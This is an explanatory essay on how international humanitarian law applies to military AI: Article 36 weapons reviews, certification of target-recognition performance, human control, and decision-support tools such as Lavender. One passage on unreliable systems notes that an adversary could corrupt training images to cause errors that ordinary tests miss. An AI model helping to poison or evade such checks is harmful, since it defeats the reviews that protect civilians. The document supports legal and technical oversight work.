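# Certification, Human Oversight and Review Bodies for Military AI under International Humanitarian Law

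## International humanitarian law and the checks on military AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups fight wars, including whom and what they may attack, which weapons they may use and how much care they owe to civilians. Much of it is in treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. The rest is customary law, which binds states generally because states follow it in practice and accept it as law. The treaties regulate attacks and weapons in general terms, so their rules can cover artificial intelligence even though the drafters did not have it in mind. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, in Resolution 79/239, that IHL applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle.

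The duties fall on states and people. A program cannot form an intention or stand trial, as the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan points out in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and works to protect people in armed conflict, wrote in a submission on military AI that the duty to comply with the law falls on a system's users, not on the system. An army that wants to use AI in attacks therefore needs people to establish that soldiers can use the system lawfully, to control it in use, and to answer for violations. States and scholars have proposed checks for each of these tasks, and some already exist.

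The matter has become urgent because autonomous weapons are in service. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and an operator monitors almost all of them in real time. The same paper describes militaries loosening these practices by widening the range of targets, deploying swarms, and using AI in target selection. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated their 2023 call for binding rules. They said the risks had intensified since then, in a statement reported in ABC News's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

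### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules on attacks are the most important here. In this body of law, an "attack" is any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, so shooting down an incoming missile with a ship's gun is also an attack.

Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature. A civilian lorry requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front qualifies only while the army uses it that way,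 and nobody may attack it once it returns to civilian use. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or who is wounded and defenceless, gains protection immediately, and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose it while they do so.

Proportionality concerns lawful targets with civilians nearby. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". For example, a single supply truck parked against a full apartment block is a lawful target, but a commander who expects the blast to bring down the building must not attack the truck. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee beforehand, including indirect harm, so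 the actual result does not settle the question.

The rule of precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. For example, if a force can destroy a bridge as easily at three in the morning as at rush hour, it must attack at night.

Applying these rules takes judgement about the particular case. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. A camera would record the same movements whatever the motive, but the thief keeps a civilian's protection if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain, and is directly participating in hostilities if the aim is to help the other side.

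### Which states Additional Protocol I binds

The fullest written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Switzerland keeps the official list of parties. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949* lists 174, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany and both Koreas. Andorra became the 175th in June 2025, when it deposited the instrument recorded in the department's *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025).

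Several of the states that matter most for military technology have not joined the protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. India, Israel and Turkey did not sign; the list of parties that the United Nations published in 2024 includes Israel only under a later protocol about a protective emblem. The United States decided against ratification in 1986, mainly because it worried that the protocol could give non-state groups, in certain circumstances, the combatant privileges that state forces enjoy (American Branch of the International Law Association, 2016). That objection has little to do with weapons, but the decision also left the United States outside the protocol's articles on weapons.

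Distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, so they bind even non-parties to Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel. They also apply in wars against armed groups, which Protocol I mostly does not cover. According to the ICRC, doubt about a target calls for every state to assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. For its parties, Protocol I adds a presumption that the person or house is civilian. Article 36 of the protocol also requires parties to review new weapons. Non-parties have no such duty under the treaty, though Khachatryan notes that they often carry out similar reviews.

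### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the ICRC's more technical description, sensors detect signals such as heat, shape, speed or sound, the system compares them with a generalised "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The definition does not mention AI, and it covers landmines and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. It excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target picked by a pilot, because the pilot made the selection.

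The example used here is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. A soldier marks a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches it. Image-recognition software, trained on pictures of military vehicles, scores every vehicle in the camera's view. When the score for "armoured" passes a threshold, the munition dives and explodes without anyone approving the strike, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

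The system's choice of target is cautious and fits the ICRC's recommendation that states restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. But the software measures how closely an object resembles the training pictures, not whether it is lawful to attack. An armoured ambulance may score high, and a wrecked tank may too, even though destroying it would no longer bring any military advantage.

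The soldier who launches the munition does not know which vehicle it will hit or when. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore be satisfied before launch that every strike the munition might make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight, would be lawful, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. It adds that this is possible only within tight limits on area, time and type of target. The ICRC is campaigning for a new treaty, so it is not neutral on how strict those limits should be. Lawyers also disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, but the ICRC's argument about timing is hard to refute, because nobody can make the legal judgement after launch if nobody acts then.

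If the munition instead finds a vehicle, sends the picture to the soldier with the label "armoured, 91 per cent", and waits, the same software becomes a decision-support system, which analyses data and suggests targets or actions to people who then decide. Such a system may feed a weapon directly, but the ICRC says in a discussion of AI in weapons that the result is not an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker. Most decision-support systems are much further removed from the firing of a weapon. Khachatryan cites Gospel and Lavender, tools that Israeli analysts relied on in 2024 to generate lists of targets, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* describes armed forces building AI into many layers of their decisions on the use of force.

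The concern with the autonomous version is that no person sees the target before the strike. With decision support, a person sees the target, or a picture and a score, but may accept the system's suggestion without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists such over-reliance among the main risks of decision support. The definition does not specify how much of a decision remains when a soldier has ten seconds for each picture.

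### The checks in order of time

Five checks can stand between an idea for a weapon and the aftermath of its use.

Legal review is the earliest check. A state developing or buying a munition has its own lawyers assess whether its forces could lawfully use it, and they produce a legal opinion, which may carry conditions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the Protocol's parties to carry out this review.

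Certification is a finding that a munition performs well enough under stated conditions. A named authority compares test results with a stated standard and decides whether to certify the munition. Certification for open country in daylight, for example, would not cover a town in fog.

A board of officials then decides whether to approve the munition for development or for service. The board may weigh policy and cost as well as law and test results.

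Commanders and operators exercise human control over a munition when it is used. They set its search area and time limit, decide whether to launch it, and can call it off if its design allows. States disagree about how much control the law requires.

When something seems to have gone wrong, commanders, military police, prosecutors or an outside review panel investigate what happened. Their findings may lead to discipline, a trial, compensation or a change to the weapon. States have a duty to investigate possible war crimes, but they have considerable discretion in how they do it.

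Additional Protocol I contains the duty of review and the duties of those who plan attacks, but it does not mention certification or approval boards, which come from states' own regulations and from reformers' proposals. The checks may also have to be repeated. If engineers retrain the munition's software on new pictures, the lawyers' opinion and the test results apply only to the earlier version. Khachatryan therefore wants legal review to recur, with signatures from legal, technical and operational authorities each time. Khachatryan also calls for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and for logs that tie each decision to identifiable people. These are recommendations, and Khachatryan names no armed force that follows all of them.

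Decision-support systems fit the sequence less well, because a program that ranks targets is not obviously a "weapon" for lawyers to review. The ICRC (2024) has argued that reviewers should still examine such tools when they are built into a weapon system or are part of how armed forces are expected to use one.

### Lawful weapons in unlawful attacks

Later checks remain necessary however strict the legal review of a weapon is, because the law separately prohibits indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Reviewers can test for this before fielding by examining how the weapon behaves in its normal or expected circumstances of use. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack.

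When a soldier launches the munition with a search time of twenty minutes over steppe that all civilians have left, anything that looks armoured very probably belongs to the enemy. If the soldier launches it over a town where aid workers drive armoured cars, he or she may be committing a violation, even though the weapon passed its review, met its standard and has the board's approval. In a similar example, the ICRC says that activating a system against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or if the user did not know what else might trigger it.

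A careful commander cannot make up for weak checks earlier on. To judge whether a launch is lawful, the commander has to know how well the sensors perform at dusk or in rain, what the software mistakes for armour, and how it responds to enemy decoys. Soldiers cannot find these things out in the field, so they depend on what testers measured and what reviewers wrote into the conditions of use. The ICRC compares using a system whose output nobody can understand or predict to firing blind, and concludes that such a weapon is unlawful in itself. In its view, this would probably include weapons whose machine learning keeps changing their behaviour after launch.

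Investigators also depend on earlier choices. Suppose the munition has hit a bus. The software may have mistaken the bus for a troop carrier, or the soldier may have drawn the search area over the wrong road. If the designers did not have the munition transmit its pictures and scores before impact, the explosion destroyed the evidence.

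## Legal review before a weapon is fielded

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. Article 36 does not define "weapon" or "new", or specify who should carry out the review or how. Russell Buchan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that the missing definitions have led to considerable disagreement among states and scholars.

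### The steps of a review

Reviewers first decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. On the usual reading, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, so the hypothetical loitering munition qualifies. The review also covers the munition's image-recognition software, since the Netherlands and Switzerland have explained that lawyers who review a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that forms part of it. "Means" of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. "Methods" are general ways of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones. If an army planned to launch fifty of the munitions at a time, the review would therefore cover that method as well as the weapon.

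The review should start early. Buchan accepts a light review while a state is still studying an idea, but expects more once development begins. A state that buys a weapon must also review it, even if the manufacturer or another army has already found it lawful, because the buyer may want to use it in ways the seller never considered. Lieutenant Van Hoofstat, a Belgian officer, explained in a discussion on the ICRC's law and policy blog that Belgium treats every weapon not yet in its arsenal as new.

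States may choose who reviews a weapon. Some have standing committees, but a single official would satisfy Article 36, and a battlefield commander with a legal adviser might too. Buchan doubts that commanders could review complex AI, since they may lack the technical knowledge and have no way to consult the engineers.

The reviewer decides only whether the munition is lawful, not whether it is good value or morally acceptable. The reviewer need not be an engineer but must understand well how the munition works. The file would have to cover the pictures engineers used to train the software, trial results in different light and weather, the size of the blast, and how the army plans to use the munition. The plan matters because reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

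Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force sets out the traditional method of review in *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. The reviewer first establishes that the item needs a review, then checks whether any rule specifically prohibits or restricts it. Next, the reviewer applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Finally, the state may add its own policy limits.

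The munition would probably pass a traditional review. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, the warhead is an ordinary explosive, and soldiers could use the munition in places, such as empty steppe, where it would hit little besides enemy armour. But the traditional method does not normally cover distinction, proportionality and precautions, which it leaves to the commander. That makes sense for a rifle, which has no part in choosing the target. Because the munition's software chooses the target, a review that ignores how well it does so misses most of the legal risk.

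Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional" step. The reviewer identifies what the software does in targeting, in this case distinguishing tanks and troop carriers from everything else, and which rules govern that function. The reviewer then determines the standard of performance the law requires, lists the settings where the army will use the munition, and obtains performance data for those settings. Testers run realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer uses the results to work out the legal risk in each setting, how much control people must keep, and who is responsible for what.

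Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, also conclude that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover the law of targeting. In 2023 the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus that reviews should consider technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target, "as appropriate" (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*). Australia has added the functional step to its internal guide, and in March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of one to two years.

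Proportionality is harder to assess in the functional step than distinction is. Testers can measure how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, but not whether the harm to bystanders will be excessive, because that depends on the circumstances of each strike. The reviewer can instead ask whether the limits on search area and time are tight enough for a commander to judge proportionality before launch.

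Another dispute concerns how much law the reviewer must apply. The Martens Clause, which Additional Protocol I repeats, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If these are independent legal standards, a reviewer might have to reject the munition because no person decides on each strike. Buchan finds no support for this reading in state practice and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. The United States has likewise said that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

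### Conditional approval

A reviewer can find that a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances, that its expected use is lawful, or that it is lawful only under certain conditions. The third finding follows from the words "in some or all circumstances", which require the review to identify any uses that would be unlawful. Conditional approval will often be the most useful outcome for AI. One of Buchan's examples is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. Another is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist for using it only in the conditions in which it works.

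Suppose trials of the loitering munition show that it recognises armour well over open ground in daylight but often confuses armoured vehicles with buses at dusk and between buildings. A sensible reviewer would approve daytime use over open country, rule out towns, and set a maximum search time, because a commander's information about who is in the area soon goes out of date. The army would write these limits into its operating procedures or rules of engagement. Engineers could also make the launch software refuse any search area that includes a town, so that this limit does not depend entirely on soldiers remembering it. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan quotes, mentions construction changes that, like this one, make certain uses impossible.

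The legal advice goes first to the people who decide whether to develop or buy the weapon. Netta Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Rain Liivoja, of the University of Queensland, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that a finding that the weapon is unlawful should override any advice in favour of using it. If reviewers find the weapon lawful, the decision-makers, who in some states sit on approval boards, may still reject it for technical, strategic or ethical reasons.

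Buchan wants the advice to reach commanders too, and calls the review a "dyadic" process, meaning that it should both clear the weapon and tell its users how to use it lawfully. This seems right, but it makes the review depend on communication inside the army. The ban on use in towns, for example, can't protect civilians if it stays in a classified file at the ministry. At a 2023 meeting in Sydney, several participants said that users and their legal advisers need to know the operational conditions for which a reviewer has approved an autonomous weapon.

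### States outside Additional Protocol I

Article 36 binds non-parties such as the United States and Israel only if it is also customary law. Wide ratification of a treaty makes custom hard to establish, because the parties may only be doing what they agreed to do. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have nonetheless sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. There is some case for treating Article 36 this way, because most states have joined the protocol and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty of review.

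Buchan points out two weaknesses in the claim that customary law requires weapons reviews. Most parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to carry them out, and the only non-parties known to do so, the United States and Israel, avoid describing them as a legal duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel has called reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not accepted that custom requires them. SIPRI (2015) considered that the duty arguably binds all states, but there is little evidence for a custom identical to Article 36.

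Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions is a better basis. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and Buchan, Goussac and Liivoja all derive a duty of review from it, as the ICRC did in 2019. Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026) argues from due diligence that a state that fields a military AI system without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Even two US Army officers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, accept something close to this. Writing in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, they say that states' commitments to respect the law, teach it to their forces and refrain from using unlawful weapons together imply a responsibility to assess new weapons.

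The two duties differ in scope, however. Buchan stresses that Common Article 1 requires a review only before fielding, not from the first study, and only against IHL. Goussac and Liivoja stress that it is broader in other respects, since it is not limited to new weapons, means and methods or to the period before use.

| | Article 36 | Common Article 1 as a basis for review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must review | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Parties to the Geneva Conventions |
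| What they review | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Any military capability that could lead to violations |
| When | From study to adoption | Before fielding, and again if the capability changes |
| Against which law | All international law binding the state | IHL |

The weakness of the Common Article 1 argument is that it derives a specific procedure from a very general promise. A government could reply that it keeps the promise through testing and training, without a formal legal opinion. But it is hard to see how a state could know that its forces can use the loitering munition lawfully unless someone with legal training has examined the trial results, even if the state does not call this a legal review.

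### Software that proposes targets

Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that limit what a review can achieve: its wide range of uses, its iterative development, its doubtful reliability, and the role of industry. The range of uses is a problem, most of all with decision-support systems, because Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods, whereas AI is a set of techniques that armies use for everything from maintenance to targeting.

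Buchan considers whether three systems that Israel used in Gaza are means of warfare. Lavender combined data to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Gospel did the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. According to the press and human rights reports on which Buchan relies, people made the final decision to attack in each case. Buchan concludes that all three are nevertheless means of warfare, because they help operators find enemy forces and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare. Buchan cites no published review of any of the three systems.

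Buchan thinks a review of Where's Daddy? would have to warn commanders that attacks on homes carry a clear risk of excessive civilian harm, especially when the target is a low-ranking fighter. The review would also have to require a careful collateral damage estimate before each strike, and remind commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are at home or using a smaller weapon.

States differ on what requires legal review. The United States reviews "weapons or weapon systems" but, according to Buchan, not means and methods more generally. A target-listing program that is separate from any weapon could therefore require a review in Belgium or Britain but not in the United States.

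A 2010 strike in Takhar, Afghanistan, illustrates what a review of weapons alone would miss. The international lawyer Emma Breeze described it in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). Analysts mapping a cluster of mobile phones believed that a Taliban official was using the name Zabet Amanullah. The strike killed a man who really had that name and was travelling in an election convoy. The NATO-led force maintained that it had hit the right person, but Breeze reports that everyone who investigated the case concluded that two identities had been merged. If so, a review of the munition would not have caught the mistake, which was in the data that put the man on the target list.

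Buchan's reading therefore fits the purpose of Article 36, but the boundary it draws can shift. A map of terrain is outside the review, but if the software starts marking which buildings look empty, planners may rely on the map to estimate civilian harm. Goussac and Liivoja, following Copeland, propose that states ask whether international law regulates any of a system's functions and review those functions, whatever the system is called. This approach also helps states address law beyond the rules on weapons. A surveillance program may raise questions about the right to privacy, and a system that informs decisions to use force in self-defence engages the law governing those decisions. A state that adopts this approach will need more lawyers with more specialities, and will have to decide which of its many AI programs to leave out.

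### When an update requires a new review

Lawyers usually review a weapon at a fixed point and assume it will stay the same. But armies increasingly acquire AI more as a service than a product, and suppliers update or retrain it while it is in use. At some point, these changes make the system "new" again, and it needs another legal review.

Buchan argues that a change requires a review if it is material, which depends on the facts. Lawyers must conduct a new review if a program that defends a state's own networks gains the ability to follow attackers into their networks, but not if engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan rejects the view of some states and scholars that AI requires continuous review. Britain's stated rule is stricter than Buchan's, since any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review.

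McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario from a May 2025 symposium that shows how hard the test is to apply. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers could retrain the software in the field, perhaps in hours. Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. The two officers argue that this central office cannot keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine.

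Retraining the loitering munition to recognise tanks with tyres on them would change neither its purpose nor its warhead, so an officer could honestly conclude that the change was minor. But the new software might also give a high score to a civilian lorry carrying tyres, which the old version ignored. The description of the update is not enough to tell whether it is material, so someone has to test the munition again before deciding.

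McKee and Colclough suggest letting legal advisers in units do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system while lawyers in the theatre of operations review changes to it. They also propose a fast-track board at the National Security Law Division, with software to help sort the cases. Approving a base system looks the most promising, provided the original approval specifies which tests the modified software must pass. The other forms of delegation are open to Buchan's objection that lawyers near the front may not have the expertise or the engineers they need.

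Copeland would spread the review over the system's life. Lawyers would inform the designers of the state's obligations at the start, decide on legality before fielding, and monitor the system once it is in service. Copeland and Buchan differ less than they appear to, because someone has to monitor a system to notice a material change. Review is also becoming a problem outside central procurement. In April 2026 the ICRC convened lawyers, soldiers and engineers in Kyiv to discuss review where many different actors develop, acquire and modify weapons. HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, describes the meeting in *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*.

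### Unreliable systems and the firms that make them

A reviewer must be able to foresee what a weapon will do in its expected use. With older weapons, testers measure accuracy and error rates, and the reviewer can assume that the next shell will behave like the last. Goussac and Liivoja give three reasons why this approach is harder to apply to AI. An AI system's inner workings may be opaque, it may fail when conditions differ from its training data, and an enemy may tamper with it. Someone who corrupts the training images, for example, could cause errors that ordinary tests do not reveal.

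Opacity is a problem even when the results are good. Buchan warns that if software distinguishes combatants from civilians in test after test and nobody can explain how, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". This is a little strong, since a long run of successes in realistic trials is evidence even if nobody can explain them. But without an explanation, the reviewer has no grounds for expecting the same results elsewhere. For example, trials on muddy ground would not show whether the munition's software had learned to recognise tanks or only their tracks in mud.

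Copeland proposes adapting legal review by testing systems in varied scenarios, while Buchan proposes limiting their use. If engineers cannot satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer can restrict it to defence, to stable environments, or to use under direct human control at all times. If that is impossible or not enough, the reviewer may have to find that the system cannot be used lawfully. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon. The number of trials needed to meet that burden is a statistical question for certification.

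The state must review the weapon, but the manufacturer has much of the evidence, including the performance data, and the people who understand the system. The obstacles Goussac and Liivoja list are trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers. The manufacturer also has an interest in the sale. Buchan quotes Justin McClelland, an earlier writer on Article 36, who warned that sellers may make "impressive assertions" about accuracy and even legality.

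Goussac and Liivoja advise states to plan in advance whether and how they will use industry's information, and to deal with the contractual barriers to sharing it. Buchan adds that a review committee can include or consult technical experts, some of whom may have to come from the firm that supplies the weapon. A state should therefore demand the data it needs, including training images, in the purchase contract, because it will have less bargaining power after it has bought the weapon.

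*Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, a fuller list of recommendations by the same two authors with Copeland, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf, was still forthcoming in 2025. It builds on 30 "elements of possible good practice" from the 2023 Sydney meeting. In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), Sanders and Cavdarski call the Sydney list nascent and hope it will gain authority as more states help to draft it.

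### How many states carry out reviews

Fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (July 2019). Buchan (2026) repeats this figure, and there seems to be no better recent count. Other figures are in the same range. SIPRI (2017) sent states a questionnaire and was able to describe the procedures of nine: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Fourteen states were the main participants in a 2015 forum on weapons reviews, according to the UK government (2016). *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that government and other experts from eight states attended a meeting on autonomous weapons in Sydney in April 2024.

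Even if all the states known to review new weapons had joined Additional Protocol I, they would be little more than a tenth of its parties. Some of the others may review in secret, and many design no weapons. But states that only import weapons also have a duty to review them, so the low number probably reflects widespread neglect.

The states that do carry out reviews publish little about them. They have no obligation to release the results, and no international body checks compliance, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, has pointed out. The ICRC's guide notes only that other parties to the protocol can ask about a state's procedures. Some governments describe these voluntarily. Australia has published its guide, and government experts presented their national practice at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous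 Weapon Systems* (2025). Individual legal opinions often remain classified. As a result, outsiders can learn that a state has a procedure but usually not whether a review has ever stopped a weapon or changed its design.

### Essential but insufficient

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews are essential but insufficient. They consider reviews essential because international law requires them and because, without international verification, reviews are the main way for states to demonstrate that they can use their military AI lawfully. The first reason is strong for parties to Additional Protocol I and reasonable for other states. The second is weaker, because a rival government has little reason to be reassured by a description of a procedure whose results it never sees. Goussac and Liivoja think that openness about the process is enough to build some confidence even if the results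 stay secret. A better reason is that commanders depend on the review to turn trial results into limits on use.

The claim that legal review is "insufficient" is harder to dispute. Better testing, contracts and procedures could ease the problems caused by the four features of AI, at least for states willing to pay for them. But a review would still only apply existing law, not create new law, which Goussac and Liivoja consider the more fundamental limit. The campaign group Article 36 made a similar argument earlier, warning that narrow interpretations and inconsistent outcomes could let unacceptable technologies into use. It wants new international rules, so it has reason to stress the point. States might converge by comparing their practices, but progress has been slow. Sanders and Cavdarski examined states' submissions to the UN discussions between 2013 and 2023 and found little development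 in positions on legal review.

Two governments could buy the same loitering munition, receive the same honestly reported trial results, and reach opposite conclusions in legal review. One reviewer might reject the munition because they believe the law requires a soldier to see each target before the strike, while the other might approve it because they believe tight limits on area and time are enough. Both governments would have complied with Article 36, and further testing could not show which reviewer is right about the law.

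## Certifying that a system performs well enough

Certification rests on measurements such as how often the loitering munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Testers can make these measurements, but they cannot settle what the law requires of the weapon. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants certification to be the main check on autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposed replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification".

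### Cummings's proposal

Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force. Cummings objected that the phrase has too many interpretations. A person might count as in control because they launched the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or because they watched its camera feed until impact and could have called it off. She expected people watching a weapon to make many mistakes because they have to absorb a lot of information in seconds. Even a bomber pilot has less control than it seems on a planned mission, because analysts pick the target and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot mainly brings the weapon to its release point, as the researcher Merel Ekelhof has also observed. Cummings concluded that people have the most meaningful control when they decide in advance what to attack and under what conditions.

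She therefore wants people to certify both the target and the weapon. A decision-maker, usually a senior one, certifies that the target is legitimate under the rules of distinction and proportionality, and states the conditions under which it remains legitimate. The manufacturer and the armed forces certify the weapon's design. They must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets better than people would in similar circumstances, copes with unexpected events, respects the rules of engagement and resists hacking.

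Cummings supports this with two cases. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with GPS-guided munitions, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the target review did not catch the error. Planners could study the building for as long as they liked, but they still approved the wrong target. A more accurate weapon would have made no difference, because the munitions hit the location they were given.

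In the other case, on 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a US radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. For Cummings, this shows how badly people can identify moving targets under time pressure, even when they are fully in control of their weapons.

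The cases support Cummings's criticism of human control more strongly than her remedy. The embassy was bombed after people did something very close to what she calls certifying the target. She replies that accountability is at least clear when a named official approves a target. In the 1994 case, software that could tell a Black Hawk from a Hind might have saved 26 lives, but the radar crew might also have saved them by passing on a message it already had.

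Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard, as she considers it much more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets. She calls such missiles autonomous, but people choose a Tomahawk's target, so it is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here. The loitering munition, by contrast, looks for vehicles that nobody has picked out. In 2019 Cummings thought no weapon relying on machine learning was good enough to do that, though she argued that armed forces would be obliged to use one that proved better than people.

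Cummings also says that US arms manufacturers have indemnity for accidents on the battlefield, and she argues that states should ban this policy rather than the weapons. Under her proposal, manufacturers and the military services that buy from them would have to certify weapons to international standards, which nobody had yet written. Liability would give firms a strong reason to test thoroughly. It could also make them more secretive, since Goussac and Liivoja list fear of liability among the reasons firms withhold data from legal reviewers. Ending indemnity would therefore work best if firms had to disclose their test results before the sale.

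### Machine vision since 2019

In 2019, Cummings cited deep-learning software that recognised a school bus or a fire engine in a normal position but misidentified it in unusual ones, such as on its side. Because battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions, she judged any weapon that relied on such software to be "deeply flawed". The finding about these errors is now historical, as it concerns older models.

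More recent models do much better on clear pictures. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose image models on 18 types of military vehicle in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. Without special training, the best model correctly identified 88.5 per cent of unobstructed pictures. The researchers then covered more and more of each picture with simulated rain, snow and other obstructions.

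One of their results suggests that anyone certifying such software should not assume that better accuracy on clear pictures means better accuracy in snow. The researchers trained the final layer of a smaller model on 16 pictures of each vehicle type, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. But its robustness score for snow, which measures how much of that accuracy it keeps on average as the snow thickens, fell from 54.0 to 36.0 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before training and 32 per cent after, so the gain of 32 percentage points on clear pictures almost disappeared in snow. The snow was artificial and the researchers ran each test only once, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

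A test on real footage gave worse results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), written partly by engineers at several European arms manufacturers, tested models on 80 new videos from military and test sites in France and Norway. The models were scored on average precision, which rises when a model finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. The best of the publicly available models scored just under 30 per cent. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, which is what a loitering munition's camera would often see.

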